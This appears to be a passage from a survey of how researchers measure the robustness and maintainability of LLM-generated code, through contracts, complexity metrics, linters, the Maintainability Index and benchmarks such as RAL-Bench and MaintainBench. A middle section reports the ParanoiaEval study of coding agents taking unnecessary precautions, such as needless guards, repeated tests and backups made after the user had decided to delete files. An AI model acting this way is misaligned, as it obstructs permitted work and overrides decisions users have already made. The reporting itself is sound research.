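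Sternfeld and colleagues graded programs by hand, with ten checks on invalid or unusual input for each of three models. The first versions passed 6 of the 30 checks. Asking for robust code raised this to 10, and TypePilot raised it to 22. The sample is small, the models are old, and such judgments are hard to make consistently. The researchers criticise a program for silently returning 0.0 for an empty list, but in their results table they count the same program as handling empty lists.

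### Preconditions and contracts

A precondition is a condition that valid inputs must satisfy. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026) distinguishes it from a postcondition, which a correct output must satisfy, and an invariant, which must stay true throughout part of the computation. Together, the three form a contract. For the price function, a precondition could be that both arguments are whole numbers of at least 0, and the postcondition could be that the result equals their product.

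A written precondition defines which inputs are invalid, but not how the function should respond to them. In "design by contract", which the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer developed, the caller must satisfy the precondition. If it does not, the function is not required to behave in any particular way.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), which introduced HumanEval+, added preconditions to the tasks as Python assertions, which raise an `AssertionError` if false. As in COFFE, the assertions filter out invalid test inputs, on the grounds that it is unreasonable to grade a program on undefined behaviour.

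*ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) instead used the same assertions to measure how often generated programs reject inputs that violate the preconditions. The LLM o4-mini first checked whether the assertions matched the task descriptions, and judged 88% of 542 tasks suitable.

To make the inputs, o4-mini translated each task's assertions into logical constraints. An SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints, then looked for inputs that break some assertions and satisfy the rest. With n assertions, there are 2^n − 1 combinations of broken assertions to try. Suppose a function requires a non-empty list and requires every number in it to be positive. The empty list breaks only the first assertion, and [3, −1] breaks only the second. No input can break both, so the solver discards that combination.

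Lim and colleagues then ran each input on the reference solution twice. They kept an input only if the solution finished normally without its assertions and failed on the intended assertion with them, which left 364 tasks. ContractEval therefore tests only inputs for which the reference solution would return an answer without raising an error if the check were missing. The price "5" would stay in the benchmark if program A were the reference but not if B were, because B crashes on it without any check.

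Five open models with 12 to 15 billion parameters gave these results:

| Prompt | pass@1 on valid input | Invalid inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original task description | 75–82% | 0% |
| Description that states the preconditions | 71–75% | 23–41% |
| The same, with examples of invalid inputs | 70–73% | 49–53% |

The 0% score is partly due to how the test defines rejection. Lim and colleagues define it as raising an `AssertionError`, though their formula for the score also mentions "an explicit rejection" without explaining what would count. Python programmers usually raise `ValueError` or `TypeError` for bad input, partly because Python skips assertions in optimised mode. All five models scored zero, which suggests that other exceptions did not count, since models sometimes raise them unprompted.

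Results improved when the prompt stated the preconditions, which shows that these models could write many of the checks but didn't unless the prompt called for them. Giving examples of invalid inputs without stating the preconditions had no effect.

Adding the checks also lowered pass@1 by 2 to 12 points between the first prompt and the last, possibly because some new assertions rejected valid inputs. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* tells agents to rerun the original tests for this reason.

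Most real code has no written contract, so a person or a program has to write one first. Models often write contracts that are too loose. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for code with machine-checked proofs, a model wrote the precondition "True", which accepts every input. Yang and colleagues tested their LLM-written input validators on inputs known to be valid. This test catches validators that reject valid inputs, but not ones that accept everything.

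Models also leave out error handling. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), agents wrote a specification and then tests based on it. When the specification included the rule that the bug violated, the tests caught the bug in 151 of 275 runs. In another 141 runs, the specification left the rule out and the tests missed the bug. In 32 of these, the agent described only normal behaviour.

*Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) uses the surrounding code to correct such mistakes. An agent infers a function's contract from its documentation, names, types and callers, and a tool called CrossHair searches for violations. If the precondition is too strict, CrossHair reports a failure when an existing caller passes a forbidden input. If it is too loose, CrossHair finds an input that breaks the function, and the agent has to determine whether the code or the contract is wrong.

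### Comparing generated code with human code

Researchers can look for missing validation without running the code. *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) compared the conditions in generated methods with those in human-written ones, using 230 Java tasks from open-source projects and four small open models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. The study discarded programs that did not compile but kept those that failed their tests, because a missing check can cause the failure. Code that passes its tests can also have robustness problems, as *Unseen Horizons* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) noted for C code that had passed its project's full test suite.

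Li and colleagues extracted every elementary condition from statements such as `if`, `for` and `while`. They then computed a relative robustness index (RRI):

RRI = (shared conditions + α × extra conditions) / conditions in the human code − 1

Shared conditions appear in both versions, and extra conditions only in the generated one. The researchers set the weight α to 1. With that value, the top of the fraction is simply the number of different conditions in the generated code, so the formula becomes:

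RRI = conditions in the generated code / conditions in the human code − 1

A negative RRI means that a program contains fewer conditions than the human version, which the study counts as less robust. On average, 43.1% of the compiled programs had a negative RRI, from 33.9% for the best model to 52.3% for the worst. Another 42.9% scored 0, and 14.1% scored above 0. The study's main result, that 43.1% of generated code is less robust than human code, is therefore the share of programs with fewer conditions, not a measure of how much less robust they were.

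Suppose a human-written method that trims every string in an array has three conditions, which check whether the array is null (Java's value for "no object"), whether its length is zero, and whether the loop should continue (`i < array.length`). A generated method without the null check has two conditions, so its RRI is 2/3 − 1, or −0.33. A generated method that keeps both checks but uses Java's for-each loop, which has no written condition, also scores −0.33, although it handles bad input as well as the human-written method.

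Li and colleagues also read 400 of the programs with a negative RRI and sorted the problems into nine kinds. Four of these made up about 90% of the problems:

- missing null checks, the most common kind
- missing checks for specific values, such as a length of zero
- missing range checks
- missing checks of true-or-false values, such as a flag for the project's current state

The other five were missing type checks, missing assertions, missing error handling, conditions that used undefined names, and conditions with the wrong boundary, such as `<` in place of `<=`. About 70% of the problems were in the first line of the method, where programmers usually validate input. The researchers had picked these programs for having too few conditions, which makes the 90% figure less striking.

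Where an `if` was missing, it was usually the model's second or third choice for the next word. Li and colleagues built RobGen, a tool that makes the model choose `if` more often in such cases. With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, RobGen raised the average number of conditions per program from 1.97 to 5.40, compared with 2.03 in the human code. But the programs reproduced only 50% of the human conditions, up from 42%, and pass@1 fell from 39.1% to 37.0%. Most of the added conditions were therefore not in the human code, yet the RRI counts them all as robustness.

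Human code is a convenient standard because it already exists, but it reflects what its programmers knew about their own projects. A programmer may leave out a null check because every caller already makes one. A model that leaves out the same check scores as equally robust, even if its code is later used where callers don't check for null.

### Whole applications: RAL-Bench

*Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses human code as the standard, but runs the generated programs. The benchmark, RAL-Bench, is based on 38 GitHub projects, including the popular Python libraries requests and click. A model receives a short description of what the application should do and a list of the modules it must provide, then writes the whole application in one go.

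Each project has on average 11 functional tests and 4 robustness tests. The robustness tests use invalid, boundary and unexpected inputs. Pan and colleagues kept a test only if the original project passed it, and removed tests that relied on undocumented behaviour. As in the price example, the original project serves as the reference oracle, but only for documented behaviour. Boundary inputs can be valid, so the robustness score partly measures correctness on edge cases.

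RAL-Bench measures five qualities. In the formulas below, g is the value for the generated application and b the value for the original project.

| Quality | Weight | Measurement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 0.36 | Maintainability Index, which static analysis computes from the source code | (g/b) / (1 + g/b) |
| Security | 0.24 | Number of high-risk findings from static analysis | (b + 1) / (g + 1), at most 1 |
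| Robustness | 0.16 | Robustness tests | Share of tests passed |
| Efficiency | 0.12 | Running time | b/g, at most 1 |
| Resource usage | 0.12 | Average memory and processor use | Average of the two b/g ratios, each at most 1 |

If the efficiency or resource tests do not run successfully, the corresponding score is 0. The overall non-functional score is the weighted sum of the five scores. Even an application that matches the original project in every respect gets only 0.5 for maintainability, so its overall score would be 82%.

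Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Functional | Non-functional | Maintainability | Security | Robustness | Efficiency | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.9 | 50.6 | 31.5 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 43.7 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 43.4 | 56.1 | 34.8 | 89.5 | 75.2 | 42.7 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 33.9 | 92.1 | 77.2 | 42.8 | 43.8 |
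| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.3 | 49.6 | 30.2 | 84.2 | 66.9 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5 | 38.5 | 57.5 | 33.8 | 94.7 | 77.0 | 41.8 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 36.4 | 58.1 | 34.9 | 97.4 | 78.3 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.7 | 56.4 | 34.5 | 97.4 | 79.7 | 37.2 | 28.3 |
| o1 | 33.9 | 55.4 | 37.4 | 92.1 | 74.1 | 36.4 | 30.4 |
| o3 | 30.3 | 55.4 | 35.0 | 96.1 | 73.6 | 35.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.9 | 51.3 | 36.1 | 89.5 | 63.5 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
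| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.8 | 55.1 | 36.9 | 97.4 | 79.6 | 29.8 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.6 | 35.2 | 26.3 | 54.4 | 41.4 | 24.8 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.5 | 57.6 | 37.5 | 96.1 | 84.1 | 35.5 | 27.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 27.3 | 52.9 | 37.3 | 92.1 | 63.3 | 30.7 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.4 | 46.3 | 32.3 | 81.6 | 65.9 | 22.9 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.2 | 28.0 | 12.4 | 56.8 | 38.4 | 18.6 | 12.4 |

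No model passed 45% of the functional tests, but most passed more than 60% of the robustness tests. GPT-4o had the best robustness score, 84.1%, although it was among the worst on functional tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-5.2 on robustness. The older models probably don't validate input more carefully. If a robustness test accepts any exception as a refusal, an application can pass because it lacks the feature being tested. Similarly, a security scanner will find few problems in an application that has little code.

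Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering, averaged 64.9% on robustness, while the others averaged 70.9%. DeepSeek-R1 accounts for the whole difference, since the thinking models averaged 71.5% without it.

To check their tests, Pan and colleagues inserted two defects into each project, 76 in all. The functional tests caught every defect, and the robustness tests caught 37.5%. That percentage must have been calculated some other way, since 37.5% of 76 is 28.5. Robustness tests need not catch every kind of defect, but with four per project the results could be far off, because a single failure lowers a project's score by 25 points.

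Pan and colleagues also sorted the failed tests by cause. Problems that stopped the application from running at all, such as missing dependencies, made up 17.2% of the failures. The rest were either wrong behaviour or what they call non-functional failures, such as exceptions and timeouts. One of their examples of a non-functional failure is a version of the mapping library Folium written by GPT-4o, which crashed partly because it lacked a method called `add_to`. That looks more like a missing feature than poor handling of invalid input.

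Extra generation steps lowered robustness. GPT-5.2 scored 77.2% when it wrote the application directly. It scored 63.7% with a round of self-repair based on generated tests, 67.6% with automatic repair of dependencies, and 69.6% when it wrote a plan first.

### Misuse of library interfaces

Another way to find missing checks is to compare code with the rules of the libraries it uses. An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs, and its documentation often sets conditions for calling them. Zhong and Wang (2023), in *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, built a benchmark, RobustAPI, from 1,208 questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow about 18 Java APIs. They checked the answers against 41 rules of three types:

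- check a condition before a call, for example whether a file already exists before creating it
- make calls in a certain order, for example closing a file after writing to it
- put a call inside a particular structure, for example a handler for exceptions when parsing a date

The checker does not run the code. It lists the calls and control structures in order and reports a misuse if they do not match the rule. The main score leaves out answers that contain no code or do not compile:

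misuse rate = answers with a misuse / (answers with a misuse + answers without one)

Llama 2 had the lowest API misuse rate when the prompt contained no example, partly because most of its answers contained no code. GPT-4 misused an API in 62% of the code it generated.

This figure is old, and it is probably higher than it would be for ordinary requests because Zhong and Wang kept only questions whose Stack Overflow answers contained a misuse. An earlier study they cite found misuse in 31% of Stack Overflow code examples, which is a reason not to treat human code as a safe standard.

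Following the rules does not guarantee robust code either. In Zhong and Wang's example of correct use, the program opens a file, reads it and closes it, all inside one `try` block. If reading the file throws an exception, the program skips the line that closes it. The handler also catches every type of exception, including ones the programmer did not expect.

### Needless guards and hidden errors

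A handler that catches everything can make a program worse, as in this version of the price function:

```python
def total_price(price, quantity):
    try:
        return price * quantty
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The misspelt `quantty` makes Python raise an error on every call, and the handler catches it and returns a price of 0. Without the handler, the first call would have revealed the mistake. Returning 0 for any invalid input would pass HumanEval-NFR's robustness rule. Functional tests would catch this error, but not a similar one in code they never run.

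Needless guards do less harm, but they make code longer and can hide which inputs the programmer expected. Counting them is difficult because the same guard can be sensible in one project and pointless in another. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 200 pairs of tasks from 50 Python and Go projects. The two tasks in a pair differ in a single fact. For example, one version of a project might show that the type system already excludes an invalid input, which makes an extra check unnecessary, while the other version does not, so the check may be reasonable. The fact is always a plain statement about the project or the task, never an instruction such as "do not add checks", so the agent has to work out for itself whether a check is needed.

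Luo and colleagues tested eight models over 9,600 runs in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. They calibrated an LLM judge against human judgments and used it to decide whether each agent had taken unnecessary precautions. Depending on the model and tool, agents did so in 11.2% to 58.7% of the runs in which the evidence had already settled how to treat the risk. Models that completed more tasks did not take fewer unnecessary precautions.

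These percentages cover more than needless guards in code. Only 8 of the benchmark's 44 situations involve risks that cannot arise, such as input that the type system excludes. The others include repeating tests that an automatic system already runs, and making backups after the user has decided to delete something. Agents did especially badly when the instructions did not specify how much checking was enough, with rates up to 68.7 percentage points higher.

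In a follow-up study with 20 developers, unnecessary precautions lowered satisfaction by 1.27 points on a five-point scale. Luo and colleagues also cite research that found overengineering is a leading reason developers undo agents' changes.

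## Measuring maintainability from the source code

The most common measures of maintainability come from static analysis, which a tool can run on thousands of programs without anyone writing a test. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a synthesis of earlier research, counted 12 studies that used maintainability measures such as rule violations and nine that used complexity metrics. But static analysis doesn't involve watching a person try to understand or change the code.

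### Cyclomatic complexity as a limit or an average

HumanEval-NFR turns cyclomatic complexity, the number of decisions plus one, into a pass or fail with a limit of 5 or 10. Studies of larger codebases more often report the average over all functions, as *Code, Commits, and Complexity in the GenAI Era* (2026) does for student team projects:

mean complexity = sum of the functions' complexities / number of functions

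Total and average cyclomatic complexity both depend on how a programmer divides the code. A function with 11 decisions has a complexity of 12, which exceeds a limit of 10. If the programmer spreads the same decisions over four functions, the total rises to 15, because every function adds one. But the average falls to 3.75, and each function can stay within the limit. This may improve the code if the four functions make sense separately. The average also falls, to 23/12 or about 1.9, if the programmer leaves the original function alone and adds eleven one-line functions without decisions.

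### Cognitive complexity

SonarSource, the company that makes the code analysis tool SonarQube, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to take account of nesting, which cyclomatic complexity ignores. The main rules are:

- Add 1 for each `if`, `elif`, `else`, loop or exception handler.
- For an `if`, a loop or a handler, add another 1 for each level of nesting around it.
- Add 1 for each run of the same logical operator, so `a and b and c` adds 1.

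A function with no branches scores 0, and returning early costs nothing. Here are two versions of an invented function that decides whether a library member may borrow a book:

```python
# nested version
def can_borrow(member, book):
    if member.active:
        if member.fines == 0:
            if book.available:
                return True
    return False

# flat version
def can_borrow(member, book):
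    if not member.active:
        return False
    if member.fines != 0:
        return False
    if not book.available:
        return False
    return True
```

Each version has three decisions, so both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. In the nested version, the three `if` statements add 1, 2 and 3 to the cognitive complexity, for a total of 6. In the flat version they add 1 each, for a total of 3. A reader of the flat version can forget each condition after checking it, instead of having to remember all three as in the nested version.

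The two measures can also rank functions in opposite orders. Cognitive complexity counts a `switch` statement once, however many cases it has. A function that uses a `switch` with six cases and a default has a cognitive complexity of 1 and a cyclomatic complexity of 7. It scores far lower than the nested `can_borrow` on cognitive complexity but higher on cyclomatic complexity.

SonarQube's default limit for cognitive complexity is 15 per function. Kadam measured averages of 7.7 to 10.7 per function for code that four recent models wrote in one attempt, so a typical function is well under the limit.

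### The Maintainability Index

The Maintainability Index combines several measures into one number. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister developed it in the early 1990s, and its coefficients come from fitting a formula to Hewlett-Packard engineers' ratings of software. A common version, which Microsoft adapted to run from 0 to 100, is:

MI = max(0, 100 × (171 − 5.2 × ln V − 0.23 × G − 16.2 × ln L) / 171)

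G is cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines of code and ln is the natural logarithm. V is Halstead volume, which *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026) describes as the amount of symbolic information a reader must interpret. Halstead volume is the total number of operators and operands in the code, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different ones. The line `return price * quantity` has two operators (`return` and `*`) and two operands, all different, so its volume is 4 × log2(4) = 8.

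A higher index is supposed to mean code is easier to maintain, but the formula depends mostly on length. Doubling the number of lines lowers the index by 6.6 points, as much as adding 49 branches would.

Averages from real code show the same imbalance. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared human-written functions from open-source projects with AI-written versions of the same functions. The human-written Python functions averaged 12.76 lines, a cyclomatic complexity of 4.02 and a volume of 611. The AI-written ones averaged 6.56 lines, a complexity of 2.47 and a volume of 274. Putting these averages into the formula gives 55.8 for the human code and 64.8 for the AI code. Length accounts for 6.3 points of the 9-point gap, volume for 2.4 and complexity for 0.2.

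The index and cognitive complexity rank the two versions of `can_borrow` in opposite order. The flat version has eight lines and the nested version six, so length alone lowers the flat version's score by 2.7 points relative to the nested one, and its higher volume lowers it further.

Radon, the tool that HumanEval-NFR uses to count complexity, adds a term for comments:

50 × sin(√(2.4 × C))

C is the number of comment lines as a percentage of the lines of code, converted to radians as if it were an angle in degrees. The term is largest when there are nearly 60 comment lines for every 100 lines of code, where it adds 29 points to the final index. The content of the comments does not affect it.

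### Linters and code smells

A linter checks source code against a list of rules. Some rules flag likely bugs, and others flag code smells, which are signs of poor design, such as a function with too many parameters, in code that may work correctly. Pylint, a linter for Python, sorts its findings into conventions (mostly style), refactoring suggestions, warnings and errors. SonarQube reports maintainability, reliability and security issues separately.

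A total count of findings can depend heavily on one rule. In Improta and colleagues' human-written Python code, 47% of Pylint's findings (202,259) were uses of an attribute whose name starts with an underscore, which by convention marks it as internal. This practice is often deliberate. In code by Qwen2.5-Coder, 37% of the findings were unused function arguments. The models received each function's signature, so a model that left out part of the functionality could easily leave an argument unused.

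The number of findings also depends on which rules are used. Improta and colleagues switched off the rules on style, naming and documentation, which in other studies produce most of the findings. Counting the programs with no findings does not avoid the problem, because there are few of them. Kadam found that SonarQube reported at least one maintainability issue in 82% to 87% of the solutions that four models wrote to 470 Python tasks in one attempt.

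### Profiling 65,663 programs

Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent comparison of models on these measures in *Beyond Functional Correctness*. They used public submissions from 73 models to LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems, on up to 1,055 problems. They took the first of each model's ten programs per problem and, after filtering, ran Pylint, Radon and SonarQube on the remaining 65,663 Python programs.

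Huang and colleagues analysed the programs that passed LiveCodeBench's tests separately, because a failed program may be short only because it is unfinished. They also divided the number of findings by the amount of code:

findings per 100 lines = 100 × total findings / total lines of code

Counting findings per 100 lines changed some results. Qwen3-235B's passing programs had an average of 5.19 Pylint findings on easy problems and 13.87 on hard ones. But the programs for hard problems were longer, and they had fewer findings per 100 lines, 33.78 compared with 45.68 for easy problems.

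The table shows averages for six of the models, using only programs that passed hard problems:

| Model | Lines of code | Comment lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Maintainability Index | Pylint findings per 100 lines | SonarQube maintainability issues per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.3 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 76.0 | 45.3 | 3.1 |
| Mistral Large | 32.3 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 52.2 | 31.7 | 8.6 |
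| o3 | 35.9 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 60.5 | 27.0 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.7 | 17.3 | 12.9 | 66.7 | 41.2 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 42.1 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 40.7 | 31.8 | 4.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 46.7 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 39.7 | 127.3 | 4.7 |

The models differed most in maintainability and structure. Reliability findings varied less, and there were almost no security findings, because contest programs don't open files, run commands or query databases. The models are from 2025 or earlier. The weaker ones solved fewer hard problems, so their averages are less stable.

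No model did best on every measure. Claude Opus 4's code had the lowest complexity, the highest index and the fewest SonarQube issues, but the second-highest rate of Pylint findings. Mistral Large's code had almost the same complexity as Claude Opus 4's but nearly three times the rate of SonarQube issues.

Some of the differences have little to do with how easy the code is to change. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B had about 94 Pylint warnings per 100 lines on hard problems. Pylint gives a warning for each line whose indentation is not a multiple of four spaces, so this model probably just indents its code differently. An automatic formatter would fix that.

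Comments probably explain much of the variation in the Maintainability Index. On easy problems, the passing programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were similar in length (12.6 and 12.8 lines) and complexity (5.7 and 6.1), but Gemini's index was 81.3 and DeepSeek's was 64.9. Gemini wrote nearly 12 comment lines per program, while DeepSeek wrote almost none.

### How correctness related to structure

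Models with higher pass rates generally wrote longer and more complex programs, with more comments. Huang and colleagues think this is because correct solutions are more complete. Among individual programs, those that passed had a higher Maintainability Index and fewer SonarQube maintainability issues than those that failed.

That advantage may come from the difficulty of the problems, since programs for easy problems have a higher index and are also more likely to pass. The published averages show no such advantage within a difficulty level. For nine of the ten models listed, the programs that passed hard problems had a lower average index than all the model's programs for those problems. Claude Opus 4 was the exception.

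I would also not use the complexity figures to compare correct code with incorrect code, because the averages were probably calculated in different ways. Grok-3-Mini's programs for easy problems had an average complexity of 8.93, but those that passed averaged 3.81, although the average length was the same to within a hundredth of a line. Even if a fifth of the programs had failed, the failures would need an average complexity of about 29 in 11 lines of code to account for the difference.

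Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis on HumanEval with 29 of the models. Models with higher pass rates did not write much longer code there, and they tended to have a higher index and fewer findings. So whether correct code looks more or less maintainable depends partly on the benchmark.

### How much of the signal is size

Improta and colleagues tested whether structural measures add information beyond code length. Their dataset has 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C. Three older models each wrote a version of every function from its original description and signature. The researchers computed the Spearman correlation between each measure and the number of defects that static analysis tools reported. This correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical).

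In human-written Java, the correlations with the number of defects were as follows, before and after controlling for lines of code:

| Measure | Raw correlation | Controlling for size |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | about 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Maximum nesting depth | about 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Halstead volume | about 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Maintainability Index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

The number of lines alone had a correlation of 0.55, higher than that of any more elaborate measure. The same was true in Python and C, and for security findings, where no correlation was stronger than 0.21 after controlling for size.

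This result is more striking because cyclomatic complexity was partly predicting itself. The most common defect in the human-written Java code was a violation of a rule against high complexity, yet little of the correlation remained.

However, the study counts warnings from tools, not the time people spend on maintenance, which is an important limitation for judging maintainability. It also does not imply that complex code is harmless. Long functions usually have more branches, and both the length and the branches may make them harder to maintain. The result suggests only that a line count would predict which functions get warnings about as well as the other measures.

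Size also explains why AI-written code scored 7 to 10 points higher on the Maintainability Index in all three languages, according to Improta and colleagues. They think the AI-written functions were shorter partly because the models left out error handling and unusual cases. A function can therefore score higher on this index because it is incomplete.

The difference in size may be mostly limited to older models. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found only small structural differences between AI-written and human-written code in real projects. Improta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks from CQBench, a benchmark they built from 27,346 tasks on which the older models' code had triggered many warnings. The model's functions had 99% as many lines as the human versions in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C.

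CQBench counts a program as clean only if it has no findings and has at least 10% of the human version's length or Halstead volume, so that nearly empty functions don't get credit. Claude's programs were clean on 27.5% of the Python tasks, 32% of the Java tasks and 14% of the C tasks. The human versions did only slightly better, at 31.5%, 39% and 17%. Most working human code fails this standard, which makes it a questionable definition of good code, even though the tasks are unusually difficult by design.

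### When measures disagree

*MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling et al., 2025) found that the Maintainability Index and cyclomatic complexity can give opposite results. On one set of contest problems, GPT-4o mini's code had an index of 57.8 and an average complexity of 6.06. With MapCoder, a system in which several LLM agents plan, write and debug the code, the index rose to 66.1, which suggests that the code became easier to maintain, but the average complexity rose to 7.32, which suggests that it became harder.

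This can happen because an increase of 1.26 in complexity lowers the index by less than 0.2 points under the formula, so small changes in length easily outweigh it. Wang and colleagues also had a model modify the code to meet a new requirement. Code from MapCoder and a similar system, AgentCoder, usually did worse on this test than GPT-4o mini's own code, despite often having a higher index. On the contest problems above, however, MapCoder's code did slightly better (25.0% against 24.2%).

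Several studies have also compared quality scores with correctness. *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) found a Pearson correlation of 0.075 between correctness and an overall quality score on 340 results from C# tasks. (A Pearson correlation also runs from −1 to 1, but uses the values themselves instead of their ranks.) Correctness was one of the score's five components, which by itself raises the correlation, so the other four were probably unrelated to correctness or slightly negatively related to it. *COMPASS* (2025) found a similar correlation, 0.089, but it ranged from −0.014 to 0.359 for individual models.

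By contrast, *Beyond Correctness* (2024) found correlations above 0.85 between readability and correctness across models. Each data point was a model's average over many tasks. A strong model tends to do better than a weak one at both, even if its readable programs are no more likely to be correct than its unreadable ones. The benchmark, RACE, also scores readability by whether the model follows instructions about things like names and comments, which strong models are also good at.

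A quality score that has a low correlation with correctness may still be a good measure of maintainability, if maintainability is a separate property, but a meaningless score could also have a low correlation. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare the score with how much work it takes to understand and change the code.

### Whether the measures predict maintenance work

Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether source code metrics predict how easily programmers can maintain code. In *Measuring the Psychological Complexity of Software Maintenance Tasks with the Halstead and McCabe Metrics* (Curtis, Sheppard and colleagues, 1979), programmers memorised and modified programs. Cyclomatic complexity, a Halstead measure and the number of statements all correlated with how accurately and quickly they made the changes. The correlations appeared mainly in badly structured or uncommented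 code and were strongest for less experienced programmers.

The best evidence from real projects in favour of such measures is *Software Complexity and Maintenance Costs* (Banker, Datar and colleagues, 1993). It studied maintenance projects on Cobol programs at a large commercial bank and controlled for other factors that affect cost. Maintenance cost significantly more when the code scored badly on module size, procedure size or branching.

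Later studies are less encouraging. *Questioning Software Maintenance Metrics* (Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus, 2012) examined four Java systems that different companies had built to do the same job. It compared the effort six developers spent on three maintenance tasks with the Maintainability Index, several structural measures, two code smells and size. The measures were inconsistent with one another, and only size and low cohesion (when the parts of a class have little to do with each other) were strongly associated with more effort. Four systems are too few for firm conclusions about any single measure.

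Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues (2013) analysed the same kind of data for individual files in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*. A plug-in recorded how long the developers spent on each of 298 files. After the researchers controlled for file size and the number of changes, none of 12 code smells was associated with significantly more effort. Controlling for the number of changes could understate the effect of smells, because a badly designed file may need more changes, and that extra work would not be counted as an effect of the smells.

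Cognitive complexity has somewhat better support. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) combined about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets from earlier experiments. People took longer to understand snippets with higher cognitive complexity and rated them as harder to understand, but the results were mixed on whether people understood them correctly. Longer snippets usually have more branches and take longer to read, so the correlation with time does not prove that counting nesting adds anything to counting lines.

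Most of this evidence is about code that people wrote. The most direct test on code by current models comes from Kadam, who rated 440 programs by hand for readability and maintainability on a scale from 1 to 5, with written descriptions of what the scores meant. Before looking at any automated scores, Kadam chose 110 programs from each of four models, spread across different benchmarks and ways of generating the code. The ratings had a Spearman correlation of −0.81 with SonarQube's count of maintainability issues, so programs with more issues tended to get lower ratings.

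A second rater, an engineer who was not an author of the review, scored 383 of the same programs without seeing Kadam's ratings or any automated scores. The two raters' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 and a weighted kappa of 0.63. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more. Both values indicate reasonable agreement for a subjective judgment.

Kadam's ratings agreed more closely with SonarQube than with another person's, possibly because Kadam was looking for the same things that SonarQube's rules cover. The automated scores may also have influenced Kadam, who describes only the second rater as blind to them. Program length could contribute as well, because the correlation is with a count of issues and longer programs usually have more of them. Neither rater had to change the code, and the figure shows at most that SonarQube's count is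 a good predictor of how one experienced reader would rate a program.

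## Measuring maintainability by changing or reviewing the code

A more direct way to measure maintainability is to change the code and see how well that goes. Most benchmarks of this kind have a model make the change, because it can modify thousands of programs cheaply. Other benchmarks have a person or an LLM review the code, or check its structure with hidden rules.

### MaintainBench: one new requirement

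Wang and colleagues built MaintainBench from HumanEval, MBPP and three collections of harder problems. They altered what each problem requires in four ways. For `has_duplicate`, such changes might be:

- Functional extension: a new function has to use the old one, for example to report which of several lists contain duplicates.
- Interface modification: the function gains an optional argument, such as a value to ignore, and old calls must still work.
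- Data structure transformation: the numbers arrive in a dictionary instead of a list.
- Error handling: the function must raise a specific exception for an item that is not an integer.

GPT-4o drafted the new problems with solutions and tests, and human experts corrected them. The result is more than 500 altered tasks.

The model under test first writes a program for the original problem. A fixed model, GPT-4o mini in the main experiment, then receives that program, the old and new requirements and one test case. It must meet the new requirement with as few changes as possible. Because the same model modifies every program, differences in the results should come from the code.

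Wang and colleagues define the cost of maintaining a program as the sum over all its future changes:

M(C0) = expected value of [M(C0 → C1) + γ M(C1 → C2) + γ² M(C2 → C3) + …]

C0 is the original program, C1, C2 and so on are its later versions, and γ is a discount that gives later changes less weight. Nobody can list all future changes, so MaintainBench keeps only the first term and averages it over the changes it tests. This misses benefits that a design brings only after several changes.

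Three measures approximate the effort needed to change the code. Pass@5 is calculated here by running the modified programs on the new tests. Code difference is the number of changed lines, also given as a percentage of the program's length. Syntax-tree similarity scores how alike the original and modified programs are in structure, from 0 to 1.

The researchers used the benchmark to test MaintainCoder, their own system. Its LLM agents analyse the requirements, choose design patterns (standard ways of organising code), plan and review the classes, and then write and debug the program. These are results for the altered problems from APPS, a collection of introductory to competition-level problems:

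| Who wrote the original code | Pass@5 after the change | Lines changed (share) | Lines changed (number) | Syntax-tree similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.5% | 140% | 17.0 | 0.589 |
| MaintainCoder with GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 29.4% | 19.0 | 0.797 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.5% | 131% | 22.6 | 0.598 |
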